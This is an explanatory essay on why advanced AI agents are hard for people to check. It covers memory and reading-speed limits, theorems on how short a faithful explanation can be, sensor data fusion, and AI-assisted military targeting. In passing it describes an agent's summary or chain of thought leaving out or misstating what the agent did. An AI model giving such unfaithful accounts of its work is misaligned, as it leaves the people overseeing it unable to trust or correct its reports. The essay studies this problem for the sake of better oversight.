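# Why advanced AI systems are hard to explain and summarise for the people who use them

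## What is the mismatch, and how much can a person take in?

Complexity mismatch is the gap between how much there is to know about an AI system and how much a person can take in with the time and attention available. The phrase is not a standard technical term. Researchers mostly study parts of the problem, under names such as explainable AI, interpretability and human oversight. The mismatch matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code runner.

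Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to match a year of invoices against the bank statements and correct the ledger. An hour later, the agent returns the ledger with 41 entries changed, a paragraph describing the work, and a trace (the record of an agent's steps and stated reasons that a user can see) several hundred steps long. Accepting the ledger with mistakes in it would be overreliance, the usual term for accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Redoing the whole job by hand would be safe, but it would make the agent pointless. The bookkeeper therefore has to choose which parts of the work to check.

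Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace this difficulty through the history of machinery. People ran early steam engines directly, through valves and switches. Engineers wrote the logic for the first industrial robots themselves, so a person could still read and change it. Systems that derive their decisions from data act faster than people react, and their decisions are often hard to understand, so Liu and Xu conclude that direct supervision becomes impossible. That is plausible for a self-driving car in traffic but too sweeping for the bookkeeper, since a ledger stays still and any entry in it can wait until tomorrow. The severity of the mismatch depends on the amount of material, the time available and how fast people absorb things.

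### Three things to understand, three kinds of tool

The agent's behaviour is what it did, such as which invoices it matched and which entries it altered. Its capability is what it can do, and one finished job is weak evidence of that. If every invoice this year was in pounds, the bookkeeper can't tell from the ledger whether the agent would convert euros correctly. The bookkeeper fills such gaps with a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, and uses it to predict what the system will do. To understand the system's inner workings, researchers study its activations, the large sets of numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. They look for patterns in the activations that they can link to a concept. Such a pattern is called a feature, and one might appear, for example, whenever the text concerns an overdue payment.

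The tools that try to help also come in three kinds:

- Data fusion combines several sources of data into one estimate or one picture, such as a single risk score for each ledger entry, computed from the bank record and the supplier's past invoices.
- A summary is a shorter account of what a system did or found, with detail left out, such as the paragraph about the 41 changes.
- An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output or took an action, such as a note that the agent reversed entry 17 because the supplier had billed twice.

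A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, often reads like an explanation, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate.

An explanation or summary can fail in two separate ways. It is faithful if it matches what the system did or computed, and legible if the intended person can follow and check it. A complete log of every database operation is faithful but illegible to most bookkeepers. A note that the agent matched invoices by number, when it matched them by amount, is legible but false. Readers notice illegibility at once because they get stuck, but they get no such warning when an account is unfaithful.

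### How many things a person can hold in mind

Working memory is the small store in which people keep material while they are using it. Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) brought together the early measurements of its capacity. In the standard test, an experimenter reads out a list and the listener repeats it; for many kinds of material, people manage about seven items. Miller wanted to know whether the limit applied to items or to information. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, so a decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits and a word drawn at random from a thousand carries about 10. If information were the limit, someone who can repeat seven digits, or about 23 bits, should manage only two or three words. Hayes, whose experiment Miller reports, read out lists at one item a second and found spans of about nine binary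 digits and about five words. The limit was evidently on the number of items, which Miller called chunks, meaning familiar units into which a person groups the input.

The limit applies to chunks, so people can remember more by making each chunk bigger. Nobody in the experiments could repeat eighteen binary digits after one hearing. But if the digits are grouped in threes and each triplet is given its own digit, 101000100111001110 becomes 504716, which is easy to remember and loses nothing. Sidney Smith spent five or ten minutes teaching such schemes to 20 people. Everyone's span for binary digits rose, though by less than the arithmetic predicted. Miller's explanation was that the translation has to be almost automatic to give the full benefit. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

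Miller put little weight on the number seven itself and suspected a coincidence. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the true figure is smaller, three to five chunks with an average of about four, and that earlier tests had let people quietly rehearse the list or combine items. Cowan relied on experiments that made this difficult, for instance by briefly showing more items than anyone could rehearse, or by having people repeat a single word while the list was presented. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes work by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs.

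The estimate of four chunks is less certain than it looks. Cowan defined a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and only weakly with the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are four chunks for a reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, and up to twelve for one who does not. Few of the studies under review measured chunks directly, so Cowan had to infer their size from the design of each task. Cowan also listed seven rival views, including that memory fades with time instead of filling up, and that different materials have different limits. The last view has some support. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people recall around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes.

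The effect of expertise on how much a person can take in is clearest in chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed positions from real games to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the board from memory. In middle-game positions the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When they scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had no larger a memory than the others but stored whole configurations, or chunks, where the beginner stored single pieces. Their study had only three players, but Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, repeated much of the design with 25 rated players and 25 people who could not report how a knight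 or a pawn moves. The players differed from the non-players on nearly every measure of their chunks, and among the players the size of the largest chunk rose with chess rating.

"A duplicate payment reversed in the next quarter" may be one chunk for the bookkeeper but is several for a newcomer. A page of the agent's database commands may be something like the random board for both of them. None of these experiments allowed notes or a second look, whereas a user with a trace on the screen can scroll back. Working memory still limits how many parts of the trace the user can compare at once, so it is easy to miss an error that shows only when steps 12, 140 and 312 are compared. It does not limit how much the user could learn about the trace in a week.

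### How fast a person can read

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) bases its figure for reading speed on eye-movement research. The eye typically rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters in that time, or 28 to 45 characters a second. This is probably too high. It allows no time for rereading, and the same passage describes speed readers who triple their rate to 700 words a minute and understand less. Their normal rate would then be about 233 words a minute, or about 19 characters a second if a word has five characters.

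An advanced typist produces about 10 characters a second, according to Zheng and Meister's figures, so one person can read roughly two to four times as fast as another can type. Reviewing a colleague's writing has always depended on that margin, but software can write faster than people read. Suppose an agent writes 200 characters a second, a round number chosen for illustration and not measured from any product. In an hour it writes 720,000 characters. The bookkeeper would need almost four and a half hours to read them at 45 characters a second, a little over seven at 28, and more than ten at 19. The reading time is the writing time multiplied by the ratio of writing speed to reading speed. Real agents pause while their tools run, which shortens the trace, but several agents working side by side lengthen it. These estimates cover reading the text once and don't include opening invoices to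 check the agent's work.

### Ten bits a second

A bigger screen or a faster feed would not help much, if Zheng and Meister are right about where the bottleneck lies. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather something like a billion. The typist again serves as the example. English is so predictable that each further character carries only about one bit, so 10 keystrokes a second amount to 10 bits a second. Formally, the rate is

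I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about which action a person will take in the next second, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. For a task done without errors the second term is zero.

The same method gives similar rates for very different activities. A competitor who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor takes in about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Some rates in Zheng and Meister's survey are higher, at 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure of 10 is best read as an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister call many of their numbers rough, and probably reliable to within a factor of two.

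The estimate counts only what affects the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in The New York Times (2024), objected that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, and that including them would raise the rate enormously. However, he found the argument close to airtight for conscious tasks.

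The estimate also leaves out most of what makes checking slow. If the bookkeeper answers yes or no to each of the 41 changes, the answers contain at most 41 bits, which would take about four seconds at 10 bits a second. Checking the ledger takes far longer because the bookkeeper has to work out which answers are right, and the bit rate of the final answers doesn't measure that work. The estimate does support the narrower point that a display can show people far more information than they will ever use to make a decision, and that the surplus doesn't help them decide.

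### Why neither "show everything" nor "show less" is enough

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that approves or refuses loans using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation listing all hundred, with the network's weights, would be of little use to anyone. An explanation naming only the one or two most important would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have gone differently without them. Yampolskiy uses "unexplainability" to mean that certain decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand a completely accurate explanation of them.

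Many users don't need a completely accurate explanation. If two of the hundred facts account for nearly all of a decision, an explanation that names only those two is nearly right, and it may be enough for an applicant who only wants to know what to change before applying again. But if all the facts matter about equally, the same short explanation is badly misleading, and the reader can't tell from the explanation alone which case applies. How short an explanation can be and still be faithful is partly a mathematical question.

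The bookkeeper has the same trouble with the trace. Reading all of it could take longer than the agent spent on the job, and the one bad entry would be among hundreds of sound ones. The summary paragraph is quick to read, but if the agent guessed at an illegible invoice and the paragraph omits that, the bookkeeper has no reason to check the trace. Whoever writes the summary must know which steps matter to the bookkeeper in order to choose what to leave out, and here the writer is the agent whose work is being checked.

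Miller's binary digits suggest that an account could be shortened without leaving anything out by putting the same content into fewer, larger units. This worked for the digits because a fixed rule turned every triplet into one digit and back, and the listeners had learned the rule. The steps of an agent's work don't follow a fixed rule like this. A tool that grouped them into units like "duplicate payment reversed" would have to group them correctly, and the reader would have to know the units already or have time to learn them.

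## How short can a faithful explanation be?

Lossless compression recodes information without losing any of it, as in Miller's example of binary digits. Lossy compression, such as the kind used to shrink photographs for the web, permanently discards detail. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) argues that explanations of AI systems are lossy and will lose more as the systems grow. An explanation can hold only so much information before it overwhelms the reader, while models keep gaining parameters, the numbers set during training. If that limit stays fixed, each explanation has to leave out a larger share of the model. Sarkar acknowledges that pictures raise the limit a little, since a highlighted photograph can convey more than a paragraph and take less effort to read. But for any one form of explanation, the loss still increases with the size of the model.

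The argument assumes that the number of parameters measures how much there is to explain. Sarkar also mentions a reason to doubt this. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained on its own. If that is right, some of the added parameters are redundant, and an explanation can ignore them. To judge how short an explanation could be, we need a measure of complexity that excludes these redundant parameters.

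### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The string "01" repeated a million times fills two million characters, but one line of code can print it, so its K is small. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. However, no general procedure can compute K. The length of any program that reproduces an object is an upper limit on the object's K, but a shorter program may exist. The combined size of a model's parameter file and the code that runs it is therefore only an upper limit on the model's complexity.

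Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation that matches an AI system on every input cannot be shorter than the shortest program for that system. Rao treats the system as a function f, which assigns an output to every input, and an explanation as a second function g that imitates f, such as a short checklist that reaches nearly the same loan decisions as a large network. K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes g, and it must stay below some limit for the explanation to be simple enough for people. The central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a small constant, the two functions differ on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

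The theorem is sound, but it guarantees only that the explanation and the system disagree on at least one input. A checklist that is wrong about one applicant in a billion satisfies it, as does one that is wrong about half of them. This weakens the trilemma that Rao derives for regulators, under which no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible explanation error. The proof measures error by the worst single input, which may suit a reactor controller, where one wrong prediction could cause a disaster, but a lender can't use it to learn how often the checklist is wrong. Rao also states that the error grows as systems get further beyond human limits, but the bound behind that statement doesn't depend on how far beyond those limits a system is.

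### A rule with twenty inputs

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent runs twenty yes/no checks on each invoice, such as whether it carries an order number, and then either pays it or holds it. The checks have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations of results. An arbitrary rule has to specify pay or hold for each combination, so writing it down takes 1,048,576 bits. Few such rules can be shortened by writing them as programs, because there are far more rules than short programs. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, the bookkeeper would need about 29 hours without a break to absorb the rule.

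Now let the explanation be wrong for 10% of the combinations. A single explanation then serves every rule that differs from it in no more than 104,857 answers. The number of such rules is about 2 to the power H(0.1) × 2^20, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a yes/no event of probability p. H(0.1) is about 0.47. Dividing the number of all possible rules by the number that one explanation can serve gives the number of different explanations required, and the logarithm of that number is the length each must have:

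(1 − H(0.1)) × 2^20 ≈ 557,000 bits.

Nearly all rules need an explanation almost that long. Accepting a wrong answer in one case out of ten shortens the explanation by less than half, and the bookkeeper still needs more than 15 hours.

Rao's theorem about random rules is more severe, but its stated range is wrong. According to the theorem, for nearly every rule on n yes/no inputs, any explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the input combinations. But with twenty inputs, an explanation could list the correct answers for three quarters of the invoice combinations and assume "pay" for the rest. That takes about 786,000 bits, which is within the stated range, and for a typical rule it errs on only about an eighth of the combinations. Rao's proof supports the claim only up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits, or 189,000 bits for twenty inputs. Even with this correction,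 a faithful explanation of an arbitrary rule would be too long for a person to absorb quickly.

### Systems with regular structure

Almost every possible rule is arbitrary in this way, but hardly any rule that a business would use is. If the agent holds an invoice whenever at least three checks fail, that one clause reproduces all 1,048,576 entries in the full table. If the decision depends on only three of the checks, it takes about 10 bits to identify them and 8 more to give the decision, one for each combination of results. A points system, in which every check has a weight and the agent holds the invoice when the total passes a threshold, takes 21 numbers. At 8 bits each, that is 168 bits, or 17 seconds at the same rate. Rao proves more generally that a system with a short program has a perfect explanation of the same length.

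Rao considers functions of continuous inputs whose output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves, and explains them by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and recording one value for each. With d inputs and a permitted error of δ, this method needs on the order of (L/δ)^d values, so the length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao takes this as a reason why AI models with many inputs are so hard to explain. But the method shows only that an explanation of that length exists, so shorter ones may be possible. For example, a function with the same output everywhere meets Rao's condition for any number of inputs, and a single number explains it. Rao also gives a lower limit, but rearranging it gives a length that grows only roughly in proportion to d.

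Real data also allow a shorter explanation, because they rarely fill the space of possible values. If records of 1,000 numbers each all lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in Rao's recipe falls from 1,000 to 10. Even then, an error of one tenth would take roughly ten billion values, which is far too many for a usable explanation. A short explanation of such a system has to come from regularity in what the system does, not from a finer table of its outputs.

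### When the task itself is complex

Nobody can check directly whether a large language model has a short description, because K is uncomputable. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, approach the question through the task. They prove that if a task is complex enough and a system does it well, no explanation of the system can be both completely faithful and short. For an input x, a desired output y and an explanation e, their inequality is

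−log Q(y|x) + |e| ≥ C(y|x),

give or take a constant and a logarithmic term. Q(y|x) is the probability that the system produces y, so the first term is small when the system performs well. |e| is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y|x) is a form of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. The inequality also holds on average over a whole task.

An explanation is completely faithful here only if a fixed program can calculate from it the probability of every possible output, to any precision. The inequality follows from this condition. Someone with such an explanation can work out the system's probabilities and then needs only about −log Q(y|x) more bits to identify y. If the explanation were short and the system performed well, the explanation and those extra bits would together make a short program for y, so the task would not be complex.

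Suzuki and Wang assume only that nobody can understand an explanation too long to read, so they don't need to define what makes an explanation understandable. A model with 7 billion parameters, which they call extremely small for 2026, occupies 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. A person reading English text day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameter file would take 14 years. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits, which is less than half the length of the approximate invoice rule above. The theorem also excludes long explanations that might be easy to understand because they are repetitive, since a repetitive text has a short equivalent.

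The limit is weak when outputs are short. A program can always print y by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) never exceeds the length of y by more than a constant. For an agent that answers "pay" or "hold", the inequality therefore places no real limit on how short an explanation can be, even though counting shows that most rules on twenty checks need about a million bits. The theorem gives that figure only if all 1,048,576 cases are treated as one input and the full list of decisions as one output. The limit is stronger for systems that write long reports or generate images, but Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the complexity of these tasks is practically impossible to calculate. They hypothesise that everyday language is complex enough for the limit to matter, because no program wrote text well before large language models did.

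Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should expect every explanation to be incomplete. This is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't help them decide how incomplete an explanation can acceptably be. An explanation fails the test of complete faithfulness whether it misstates one probability in the tenth decimal place or misdescribes half of the system's decisions. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work.

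### Trading understanding against effort

A designer has to decide how much detail is worth its cost to the reader. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, turn that decision into an optimisation problem and test it on people. The information bottleneck is a method for sorting inputs X into a smaller set of categories Z while keeping what is relevant to some quantity Y. It chooses the categories that maximise

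I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. The first term measures how much information the categories provide about Y. The second measures how much detail about the inputs they retain, which Sanneman and colleagues call complexity, and β sets how heavily that detail is penalised. Putting every input into one category retains 0 bits, while using eight equally common categories retains 3. As β rises, the method merges more categories.

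In the first experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid had a score between −1 and +1, and participants had to find the path between two squares with the highest total score. The scores either decreased smoothly away from one best square or varied at random. Participants saw a map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions. They then ranked features of the grid by importance, drew the best path they could, and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Some maps were deliberately unhelpful. They were built to predict a square's column instead of its score, which produced vertical strips. These maps could be as complex as the good ones, but they predicted the scores badly, an error that Sanneman and colleagues call distortion. A second experiment replaced the squares with colours, whose scores depended on how much blue they contained.

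The analysis used 45 of the 51 people who completed the grid experiment and 45 of the 47 who completed the colour experiment. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

| Setting | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random scores | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smooth scores | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
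| Colours, smooth scores | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped scores | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood the scores less well when distortion was higher. Some of this is almost inevitable, because a person who reads a distorted explanation correctly will still rank things wrongly. The evidence linking workload to complexity is weaker. The correlation was significant in only one of the four settings when each was analysed separately, though an effect appeared in both experiments once Sanneman and colleagues pooled the settings and allowed for differences between people.

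The weak path results for colours are probably due in part to lucky guesses. The layout may also have contributed, since participants had to read the map in one place and apply it to a grid in another, a difficulty that bits don't measure. The study was also limited in scope. Its maps had at most eight regions, the researchers knew the true scores, and the exact method slows down considerably on larger problems.

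The example of the vertical strips is the most useful one for the bookkeeper. Grouping the agent's 41 changes by date may give as short a list as grouping them by cause, but only grouping by cause is likely to expose a kind of correction that was mistaken. Someone has to choose Y before the method can find the best categories for predicting it.

### Why an explanation can leave things out

Sarkar concludes that explanations of AI systems may never catch up with the systems' complexity, and that this matters less than it seems. People often explain their own behaviour without describing their neurons. An employee who arrives late blames a cancelled bus, which omits nearly everything that happened that morning but tells the manager what they wanted to know. Drawing on research in philosophy and the social sciences, Sarkar observes that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead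 of another, and expect a few selected causes in reply. For example, a mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's share of the dessert is asking him to justify not sharing equally.

The theorems don't apply to questions of this kind. Suppose the agent holds an invoice and reports that it would have paid if the invoice had carried an order number. Naming one check out of twenty takes fewer than 5 bits. The report covers two of the 1,048,576 combinations, but it can be exactly right about both, even if the rule as a whole is arbitrary. The bookkeeper can use it to fix this invoice, but has very little basis for predicting what the agent will do with the next one. Whether it is a good explanation depends on which of those the bookkeeper wanted. Sarkar notes that people generally infer from context, without effort, which question is being asked, and suggests that users of very large models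 may need new ways to indicate which one they mean.

Rao's policy advice fits this better than the trilemma does. A legal demand for "full explainability" is in effect a demand for zero error, which requires an explanation as complex as the system. Rao recommends that regulators state the purpose of an explanation, the cases it must cover, and how much error they will tolerate. Sarkar adds that many uses need no explanation, since people seldom want one from a film recommender or a search box. But Sarkar also points out that the same general model may do both trivial and risky work, which makes this less reassuring.

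The kind of compression matters as well as the amount. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, but shorthand doesn't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. For Queloz and Beckmann, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes compression possible, since whatever it predicts needs no separate record. They write the total length of a description as

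L(M) + L(D|M),

the length of the model plus the length of whatever the data contain that the model fails to predict. If rain always arrives in six-hour bands, a day's weather record shrinks from 24 hourly entries to a starting time and any exceptions.

An agent's summary could give a general rule and list the exceptions. For example, it could say that the agent matched all the invoices by number except for six, which it lists and which it matched by amount. This summary is short, and it is faithful because the exceptions supply what the rule leaves out. If there are hundreds of exceptions, the rule was a poor one, and the reader can see that from the length of the list.

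Shortness doesn't guarantee clarity, however. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the rest from a single operator meaning "not both", but "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). Queloz and Beckmann use this example to show how a smaller vocabulary can make each statement longer and harder to work with. Conversely, people can learn to predict some algorithms that take a very long program to write out. A limit on K is therefore only a rough guide to what people can understand.

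Queloz and Beckmann trace the human preference for simple principles to four pressures. A person's understanding has to predict events, and it has to be small enough to remember and use. There are also two social pressures, because experts must be able to show others quickly that they understand, and teachers must be able to pass their understanding on. A system trained only for predictive accuracy doesn't need to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment. If they are right, a simple principle may describe a system's behaviour even though the system doesn't store that principle anywhere in a readable form, so finding it is a separate task. Rao recommends addressing the problem earlier, by designing models that avoid needlessly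 complex behaviour.

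## What does data fusion gain, and what does it hide?

Data fusion combines data from several sources into one result. It grew largely out of military work, where many sensors measure the same thing and nobody has time to compare their readings by hand. A merged estimate can be more accurate than any of the individual readings. But users usually no longer see those readings, which they may need to notice that a source is wrong.

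### From separate readings to one picture

Suppose a harbour uses a radar and a camera to monitor a narrow channel. Before the software can combine their readings, it has to align them to the same map and the same clock. If the camera's clock is ten seconds out, a boat travelling at 4 metres a second will appear in two places 40 metres apart.

Next, the software must match readings of the same boat, a step engineers call association. With ten boats in the channel and one reading of each boat from each instrument, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair the readings. A common method finds the pairing with the smallest gaps overall, but leaves readings unpaired if the gap between them exceeds a set limit, called a gate. The software then combines each pair into one estimate of a boat's position. It can also assess the situation, for instance by working out that three boats are travelling together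 and will cross a ferry's route. Finally, it draws one symbol for each boat on the harbour master's screen.

The standard US military scheme for these tasks is the JDL model. It is named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a defence research body whose data fusion subgroup drew it up in the late 1980s. Its designers have revised it several times, and a widely used version has five levels.

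| Level | What the system estimates | Harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patterns in the raw signal | An echo that stands out from the waves |
| 1 | The state of one object | A boat's position, speed and type |
| 2 | Relations between objects | Three boats are travelling as a convoy |
| 3 | What may happen next | The convoy will cross the ferry's route |
| 4 | How well the system itself is working | The radar is out of line with the camera |

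Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* gives scene understanding and analysis of how a force is organised as examples of Level 2, and notes that Level 3 was originally called threat assessment. The levels sort problems by kind and need not run in order. Knowing that three boats form a convoy (Level 2) helps to locate one of them when the camera loses it (Level 1). Mistakes at one level can also cause mistakes at another. If the software labels a fishing boat as a patrol boat, it treats the convoy as a naval formation and changes its forecast of what the boats will do next. Some versions add a Level 5 for the person who uses the result, since the original scheme barely covered what that person understands.

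### Two sensors that disagree

Now let the radar put a boat 100 metres along the channel while the camera puts it at 140. Each instrument has a standard deviation of 10 metres, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 10 metres of the truth. The usual method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared), which gives precise instruments more influence:

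x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Here x₁ and x₂ are the readings, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations, and x and σ the merged position and its standard deviation. The two instruments are equally precise, so the merged position is halfway between their readings, at 120. Its standard deviation is the square root of 50, or about 7 metres. If both instruments are working properly and their errors are independent, the smaller standard deviation reflects a real gain in accuracy.

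However, the second formula doesn't use the readings, so it gives 7 metres whether the instruments read 119 and 121 or 100 and 140. The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of about 14 metres, so a gap of 40 is 2.8 standard deviations. Two working instruments measuring the same boat would differ by that much about once in 200 times. A display that draws the usual 95% range around the merged position places the boat between 106 and 134 metres. That range excludes both 100 and 140, yet it is narrower than the range from either instrument alone.

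The radar or camera may be faulty, or their clocks may be out of sync. There may also be two boats, in which case the screen shows one boat in a place where there is none. A gate of three standard deviations merges these readings into one symbol on the harbour master's screen, while a gate of two keeps them separate. But the tighter gate would also split about one in 22 genuine pairs, adding boats that don't exist to the screen. An engineer chose the setting long before the boat arrived, and the harbour master may never have heard of it.

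One remedy is to widen the error when the readings conflict. Particle physicists often do this when they average measurements that disagree by more than their stated errors allow. Their method multiplies the 7-metre error by 2.8 to give 20 metres. The 95% range then runs from about 80 to 160 metres and includes both readings. This represents the uncertainty better, but the harbour master still needs the original readings to decide whether to repair the camera or look for a second boat.

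### One report counted twice

The formula also assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose only the radar has detected the boat, at 100 metres, and its report arrives both directly and through a coastguard feed that does not name the radar as its source. Software that treats these as two separate sightings will again report a standard deviation of 7 metres, although the true figure is still 10. Four copies of the same report would reduce the reported figure to 5 metres, and a hundred copies would reduce it to 1.

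For two equally precise reports, the correct variance of the average is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2,

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Independent reports have a correlation of 0, which gives the 7 metres. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, which gives the original 10. In practice, engineers often don't know ρ, and setting it to zero makes the result look better than it is.

Copies can also outweigh a correct reading. If a system merges three copies of the radar report with one camera reading of 140, it gets a position of 110 with a standard deviation of 5. The camera may be right, but its reading is six of those standard deviations from the merged position, so it looks like an obvious fault.

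Software can discard copies if every report carries a tag identifying its source, but this fails if a system along the way drops the tag. Covariance intersection, a more cautious rule, avoids overstating precision when the correlation between reports is unknown. It leaves the standard deviation at 10 for the two radar reports. It does the same for the radar and the camera, so it loses the added precision that comes from combining independent sources.

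Written records have the same weakness. If an invoice and a supplier's statement both come from the supplier's software, their agreement is little evidence that the amount is right.

### The F-35

The association problem arose on a large scale in the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. The aircraft has a radar, six infrared cameras around the airframe, a targeting camera and receivers that detect enemy radar. Several F-35s can also share what they detect over a data link. Pilots of older fighters had to compare separate displays in their heads. The F-35's designers wanted software to do this, so that the pilot would have a single picture and more attention for tactics.

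In January 2015 the Pentagon's operational test office reported that the F-35's fusion was still deficient, both among the aircraft's own sensors and with data from outside, and that its infrared cameras produced many false alarms and false tracks. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the programme, described one cause that March. When several F-35s saw the same threat from different angles, their readings differed slightly, and the software could not determine whether there was one threat or more. The test office later reported that test teams had switched off some sensors to get rid of the extra tracks. It judged this workaround unacceptable for combat because it defeated the purpose of fusion.

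The repairs came in successive software releases, and each release needed new test flights. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 966 open deficiencies across the whole aircraft in January 2018. Developmental flight testing ended that April, more than three years after the January 2015 report, and formal operational testing ran until 2023. The testing covered far more than fusion, so these dates give only a rough idea of how long the fusion faults took to fix.

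### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The F-35 tracks objects for one pilot or a small formation. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the US military, combines intelligence for an entire campaign. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to analyse drone video with AI, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (2026). Maven merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in a single interface, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Recommending weapons and planning strikes go beyond fusion, because later versions of the JDL model separate estimating what is there from deciding what to do about it.

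Accounts differ widely on how much the language model inside Maven influenced what the military attacked. Military Times reports that the model, Anthropic's Claude, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it had the smaller job of scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

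The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but staff had started checking targets earlier. Bloomberg later reconstructed the preparations from interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, Bloomberg found that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within a few days, whereas earlier operations had allowed weeks or months. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. If "a few days" means five, one team working around the clock would have about seven minutes for each target. Several teams working in parallel would have longer,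 but each target also had to pass through several stages of review.

The gain in speed is better supported than any gain in accuracy. Military Times cites older Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which had increased. This doesn't show that the AI caused the increase, since a military campaign can change in many ways at once.

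### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A local prosecutor put the death toll at 156, after earlier reports of 168.

The school had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A fence or wall separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) also showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and walls in blue and pink. But when the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war, it still labelled the building as military. In JDL terms this was a Level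 1 error. The coordinates were accurate, but the record of what stood there was about ten years out of date.

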